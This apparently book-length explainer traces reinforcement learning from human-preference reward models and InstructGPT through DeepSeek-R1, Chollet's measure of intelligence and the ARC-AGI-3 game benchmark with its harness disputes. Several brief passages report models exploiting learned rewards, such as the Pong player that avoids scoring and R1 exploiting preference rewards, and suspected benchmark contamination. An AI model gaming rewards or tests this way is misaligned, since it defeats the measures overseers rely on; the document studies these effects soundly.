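All the applications above had an automatic score, even if people had to design it, but most writing has no such score. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for building a score from human judgements, using Atari games and simulated robots to develop it. The method later became a standard step in training language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

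### A reward learned from comparisons

It is hard to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, but most people can tell which of two attempts went better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system around such comparisons. It runs three processes at once:

1. A program plays a game or controls a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning trains it to earn more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model.
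2. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to predict the person's choices.

The reward model gives clip A a total reward R_A and clip B a total R_B. The predicted probability that the person picks A is

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is about 73%. The formula is the same as Elo's but in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. The reward model therefore rates clips much as Elo rates players, from the results of pairwise contests.

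On eight simulated robot tasks, a program trained on 700 comparisons, without ever receiving the real reward, did nearly as well as one trained on that reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the program improved at most of the seven Atari games but often did worse than one trained on the game's own score, and it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than one trained on the game's score because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

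The program could exploit a learned reward just as it could a hand-written one. When all the comparisons came from early in training, the reward model had been trained on few of the situations that the program reached later. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score, so the rallies went on endlessly. Christiano and colleagues therefore recommend collecting comparisons throughout training.

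### From Atari to GPT-3

GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it to follow instructions in three steps and called the result InstructGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
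2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, trained the model to write responses that the reward model rated highly, using 31,000 prompts.

Training follows the same order as AlphaGo's, with imitation first and reinforcement learning second. But the task is much simpler for the algorithm than Dota 2 was. The model gets a prompt, writes one response and receives one reward, and the episode ends. There is no opponent, and the simulator only supplies the next prompt.

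Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward:

β × log(p_new / p_imitation)

where the two values of p are the probabilities of the response under the new model and under the model from step 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a response 100 times more likely. The penalty is then 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds more than that to the predicted reward. AlphaStar had a similar penalty to stop it from abandoning human strategies. In InstructGPT, the penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange responses that the reward model overrates.

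The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in this training. GPT-3 could already do many of these tasks with a carefully worded prompt, so this training probably did more to make existing abilities easier to use than to add new ones.

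The score was much less certain than the result of a Go game. Two contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases.

### Answers that a program can check

Answers in mathematics and programming can be scored more reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used such scores to train a language model with 671 billion parameters. The model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero.

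Suppose the question is "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?" The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box. A short checking program compares the boxed answer with the stored answer, 5050, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model also gets a separate reward for putting its reasoning in the right place. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on test cases.

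The model writes 16 responses to each question, and each response gets an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right responses more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, limiting the size of the change much as PPO does. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimisation. It needs no value network, because the group's average serves as the prediction. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

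The checker scores only the final answer, not the reasoning. A response that makes two errors but still arrives at 5050 gets the full reward, while one with a sound method and a slip in the last line gets none. AlphaGo's self-play rule had the same flaw, because it rewarded every move in a won game, including any bad ones.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses, or about 5.3 million responses. AlphaGo Zero played close to that number of games in its three-day run, so the amount of trial and error was similar if one response is comparable to one game.

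Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, R1-Zero began as a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. That text included many worked problems in mathematics and code, and some answers by OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. In this respect R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same response and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added human-like examples, more reinforcement learning and learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the score rose to 83.3%. R1 also solved about 75% of the AIME problems for 2025, which appeared after its training, so it had not simply memorised old answers. DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without this kind of training, solved 22%.

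DeepSeek used the learned rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because with more steps the model started to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added R1, similarly explains that checkable rewards came first to build up fragile reasoning skills safely, and that preference rewards followed once those skills were solid.

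### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

Neither InstructGPT nor R1 uses tree search, though DeepSeek tried it, following the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the language model split its answers into steps so that Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value network, could explore different continuations of each step. It then trained both the language model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

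Guo and colleagues give two reasons why AlphaGo-style search didn't work at scale. First, text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but then the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the value network, which guides every step of the search, was hard to train to judge half-finished arguments, so the language model did not keep improving from one cycle to the next as AlphaGo had. They add that their failure does not prove the approach impossible.

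Eric Jang, the robotics researcher who rebuilt an AlphaGo-style program, gave a similar explanation in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang* (2026). In Go, the rules limit the number of moves, and the value network can learn from definite results, so a search can stop early and still get a good estimate. He also pointed to the bonus that steers AlphaGo's search towards rarely tried moves. It works because the search returns to the same few moves until their average values become reliable. A language model with 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible continuations of ten tokens, and it will almost never produce the same long continuation twice. Almost every visit count therefore stays at 0 or 1, and each average rests on a single attempt.

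Jang also suspects that such a search would favour obvious thoughts that are correct but do not help solve the problem. He expects researchers to return to look-ahead in some form, and thinks it suits mathematics better than business negotiation, because a mathematician can often tell which lines of argument have failed.

Results in formal mathematics support him. AlphaProof and Aristotle, the theorem provers described earlier, both combine a learned model with tree search. Because they write in Lean, each point in the search is as well defined as a position in Go. Their success does not solve the problem DeepSeek had with ordinary prose. Guo and colleagues found that search could improve a model's answers there when it used a value network trained beforehand, but they could not use search to improve the model itself over many rounds.

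Tree search gave AlphaGo Zero separate feedback on every move, which language models trained without it do not get. R1-Zero received one reward for a response of thousands of tokens, with no direct indication of which tokens mattered. Jang and Patel recall that Andrej Karpathy described this as getting supervision "through a straw".

### Prior knowledge as the missing ingredient

If learning from a single reward is so inefficient, its success needs explaining. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) says that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", and credits what the models had learned from text. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what a system knows before training starts, and says researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm. He lists the ingredients that finally worked as large-scale training on text, more data and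 computation, and letting a model reason before it acts. According to a summary on BestHub, Yao also argues that Gym and Universe, OpenAI's early collections of reinforcement learning tasks, had standardised the environments but could not bring the progress that strong priors later made possible.

A calculation based on one that Patel presents to Jang shows why prior knowledge matters so much. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" by choosing among 100,000 words at random. If someone tells it the right word, it gains log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. In reinforcement learning it finds out only whether its guess was right. When the chance of success is p, this gives on average

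−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With p at 1 in 100,000, that is about 0.0002 bits, because the result is almost always "wrong" and the model could have predicted as much. R1-Zero started with a 15.6% success rate on the AIME. At that rate each response provides about 0.6 bits, over 3,000 times as much.

DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. Its first attempts used models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size was probably not the only factor, though. A different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version.

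Yao agrees with Lake and colleagues that prior knowledge is important, but sides with their opponents at DeepMind on where it comes from, since language models learned it from data and nobody had to write it in by hand.

### Whether games were a detour

In an interview with Patel in October 2025, Karpathy called the field's focus on games a misstep. That judgment follows from Yao's argument. If the agents of 2016–2019 mainly lacked general knowledge, making them better at Dota 2 would not have supplied it, and the effort might have been better spent on language models from the start.

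Work on games contributed something to the language models that replaced game-playing systems. Christiano and colleagues tested their reward model on Atari games and simulated robots, where they could compare its results with the real score, which they could not have done with essays. OpenAI then used PPO for both Dota 2 and InstructGPT. Researchers might well have developed the same methods on other problems, so this does not prove that games were necessary.

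In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue that AI has come to depend too heavily on human data and must return to learning from experience. The results of DeepSeek's R1-Zero give this argument some support. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 75.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while R1, which had also learned from human-like examples, scored 78.8% and 71.5%. But R1 scored slightly higher on the AIME and was far better at following instructions. DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so the examples may not have caused R1's lower scores on the first two tests.

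Neither model shows whether a system could learn without human text. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but only after training on trillions of tokens of text, and people had written the questions and the stored answers. AlphaGo Zero needed none of this because the rules of Go could generate positions and decide the winner. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. This is a sign of how strongly he believes in the approach, but the company's results will be better evidence of whether it works.

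### What this means for the dispute of 2016–2019

The builders of the game-playing systems were right that their learning methods could be useful far beyond games. PPO was used to train agents to control video-game heroes and later, with few changes, to train language models to write text. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning also became a common way to train language models. This is strong evidence against the claim that the methods themselves were narrow.

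The use of reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT is not evidence that the earlier game-playing systems were general. OpenAI did not build InstructGPT from the Dota 2 network, and nothing that network had learned about heroes or gold would have helped. InstructGPT's general knowledge came from text. In 2018 Irpan, one of the skeptics, proposed remedies for reinforcement learning that came close to predicting this combination of learning from text and reinforcement learning.

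The skeptics' objection about simulators looks weaker for text than for robots, because a language model can attempt a maths problem millions of times without any simulated physics. Their objection about scoring has held up better. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can check reliably, but they could not find a dependable reward for writing, so for that they used human-written data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

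Reinforcement learning also needs scores that can be computed quickly. R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3's result on the 2024 AIME from 39.2% to 79.8%, but on a test of repairing real software it improved only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the time it takes to evaluate each attempt, which kept them from using much reinforcement learning on such tasks. They treat this as an engineering problem and propose running the evaluations in parallel with training.

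For many other tasks, the difficulty is deciding what to measure. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that works on AI training, said that with real tasks people often have only a gradually improving idea of what the system should have done. Someone who wants to train a model on such tasks has to build the task, the setting and a score that remains sensible in situations its designer did not foresee, all of which games already provided.

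## Agents in games they were not trained on, 2019–2026

Reinforcement learning had spread to language models, but the networks that won at Go and StarCraft still could not play any other game. François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on that kind of limitation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), published days after DeepMind's final AlphaStar paper.

### Skill and what it costs

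Chollet objected to judging machine intelligence by comparing programs with people at board games and video games. A person's skill at Go is evidence of an ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing Go and everyone has limited time to practise. But developers can give a program the same skill through unlimited practice or built-in knowledge. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly without learning anything, by looking up the best move in a table of the game's few thousand positions.

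He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, his formula amounts to

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples do not supply. Priors are the share that the system already had before training. Experience is the useful information it met during training, and a slow learner pays again each time it fails to absorb the same fact. (The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over possible courses of training.)

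Suppose the training examples leave out half of what a new task requires, so the difficulty is 0.5. A learner with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4 has an efficiency of 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. A second learner with the same priors needs experience of 4.9 to reach the same skill, so its efficiency is 0.1. AlphaZero would have a low efficiency because its experience was high and its difficulty was low. It needed tens of millions of games of chess, and its matches resembled the games it had trained on.

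Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that could do the task, and no general procedure can find that program. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems.

Others question the definition. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. It is also debatable whether prior knowledge should count against a system, since a doctor's training is what makes her useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system could outdo an educated adult at tasks that need knowledge and still fail Chollet's puzzles. Efficiency is still the relevant quantity in the dispute about game players,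 because the skeptics accepted that the programs were skilled and objected to how much practice and preparation the skill had taken.

Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-made operations. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on such puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

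Developers eventually found a way to train models to do well at these puzzles too. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

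### Generated worlds, commercial games and Pokémon

DeepMind had meanwhile tried to train less specialised game players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space in which a program generates both the landscape and the game. A player's goal might be to get near a particular object or to keep it out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind trained a series of agents by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. Each generation began by learning from the previous generation's best agent, and the training process kept adjusting its measure of progress across the whole range of tasks.

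The final XLand agents showed some ability on all but a small percentage of the games that DeepMind had held back for testing, and people could not have done the remaining games either. This is broader than learning new levels of one game, as the CoinRun networks did, because the goals changed as well as the layout. But the physics, the controls and the terms used to define goals stayed the same, and the people who designed the training games also designed the test. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from situations that are also new to its developers, and XLand is evidence about the first kind, which is easier.

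With SIMA (2024), DeepMind moved to commercial video games made by other companies. The agent saw the screen, used a keyboard and mouse, and followed short instructions in plain language. It learned mostly by imitating people. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor built on Gemini, Google's language model. DeepMind tested both agents in games it had left out of their training. These tests measure whether an agent can use familiar words and controls in an unfamiliar game. The agent does not have to discover the aim of the game, because the instructions supply the goal.

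Language models also began to play games that nobody had specifically trained them to play. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with help from an independent developer's software, which read information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text. The model could also call on other copies of itself to plan routes. The result therefore reflects both the model and the software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat *Pokémon FireRed* with software that gave it only the picture on the screen.

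Pokémon is a poor test of whether language models can learn a new game, because their training data includes many online guides to it. A better test is *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed the model winning one of the game's randomised daily challenges, but this was a single run, and the game is a sequel to a well-known one.

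### How ARC-AGI-3 builds its games

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make games that no model could have read about. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 of them. Anyone can play the 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games are for testing commercial models, and the other 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practising on the public set should help less.

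At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, this means pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or selecting a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out from experience how the game works and what counts as winning. Later levels add new complications.

The designers allowed only ideas they consider basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the intentions of other creatures. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were really different, they tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could get past the introductory level by luck.

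Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

### Putting a price on experience

A preview competition in the summer of 2025 ranked programs by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. These rules favoured brute force, and the top two programs both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. The winner, from Tufa Labs, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen,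 and scored 12.58%. The second-place program built a map of all the screens it had seen.

The scoring of the full benchmark makes that approach almost worthless. For each level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model gets nothing for levels it does not complete.

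Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5. A model matches the human baseline on the first two, needs twice as many actions on the third and cannot complete the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%, even though it completed 60% of the levels. The final score is the average over all the games, with each game's score capped at 100%.

This rule is directly relevant to the skeptics' complaint about simulators. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games without any penalty to its result, whereas every action a model takes in ARC-AGI-3 counts against its score. The model can think for as long as it likes between actions, so the test measures how much experience of a game it needs, but not how much computation.

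ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In the benchmark paper's revised figures from April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

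### Why one model has two scores

A harness is software that shows the model each new screen, passes the model's action to the game and controls what the model can remember. It can also contain a great deal of human intelligence. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed using three other public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness. For a demonstration on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize put as much human knowledge of the public games as it could into a harness, which scored 95.3%.

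ARC Prize's original policy was to test models with one short prompt and no tools, because a high score from a harness that supplied strategies would repeat the old problem of people shaping the setup by hand.

OpenAI objected in July that the official harness also took information away from its models. After every action, the harness deleted the private reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol produces before it replies, so the model could see its earlier moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, a process it calls compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

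ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
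|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The reasoning setting hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why, but it may be that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

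Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's description of the adapter does not support this explanation for ARC-AGI-3. The adapter keeps the model's own reasoning and adds no hints about the games, so it differs from a harness that contains people's strategies.

Companies' scores should be compared under the same conditions, so it is misleading to set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. For comparisons with people, I think the adapter is fairer, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize still maintains that a future general AI should manage with the Standard harness.

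### Astra against the human players

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, which makes it stricter. ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

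Frontier models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even when a model solved a game, it would need much more exploration than a person.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. In a separate test, a harness called PRO-LONG let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

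MuZero needed a huge number of games to learn a simulator, but Astra wrote one for an unfamiliar game while playing it, along with a search algorithm that used it. The human testers had no such tools, so this version of the test measures what the model can do with a computer. The result is still a strong answer to the complaint that people had to set everything up by hand.

### What remains of the old claim

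In 2019, no leading game-playing system could take up an unfamiliar game. AI can now do this with small, turn-based puzzle games. Astra learned dozens of games that its designers had not prepared it for individually, without any change to its parameters and usually with less trial and error than people needed.

The claim is still true of the systems it was originally about, and Astra's success is not evidence that training on Go or Dota 2 leads to general ability.

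It is less certain that the games were new in Chollet's stricter sense. By September, ARC-AGI-3 had been public for six months and OpenAI had studied the public games closely, so its researchers knew what kind of game to expect, even if they had never seen the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them, which would improve its score without making it better at anything else. There is no published evidence that OpenAI did this. There is also a small risk that the semi-private games could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it.

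ARC-AGI-3 also tests quick learning rather than mastery. Astra needed to become competent at each game within what would be a few minutes of play for a human. Nobody has shown that it could beat the best Go players after practising on only 50,000 games, a milestone in the 2016 survey of researchers. It comes closer to another milestone in that survey, matching a human novice at a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes of play. But most computer games run in real time, while ARC-AGI-3 waits for the model's next move.

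ARC-AGI-3 has most of the conveniences that Kurenkov listed in 2018. Its games wait for the player, are deterministic, offer a limited choice of actions, restart when a player fails and recognise a win automatically. The main difference from Go is that the player does not know the rules or the goal. The goal is only partly open, because the prompt includes an instruction to win and the designers have decided what counts as winning. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling Astra a general intelligence. It describes the games as closed-ended and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

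Astra's efficiency also depends on how it is measured. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered each of the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.
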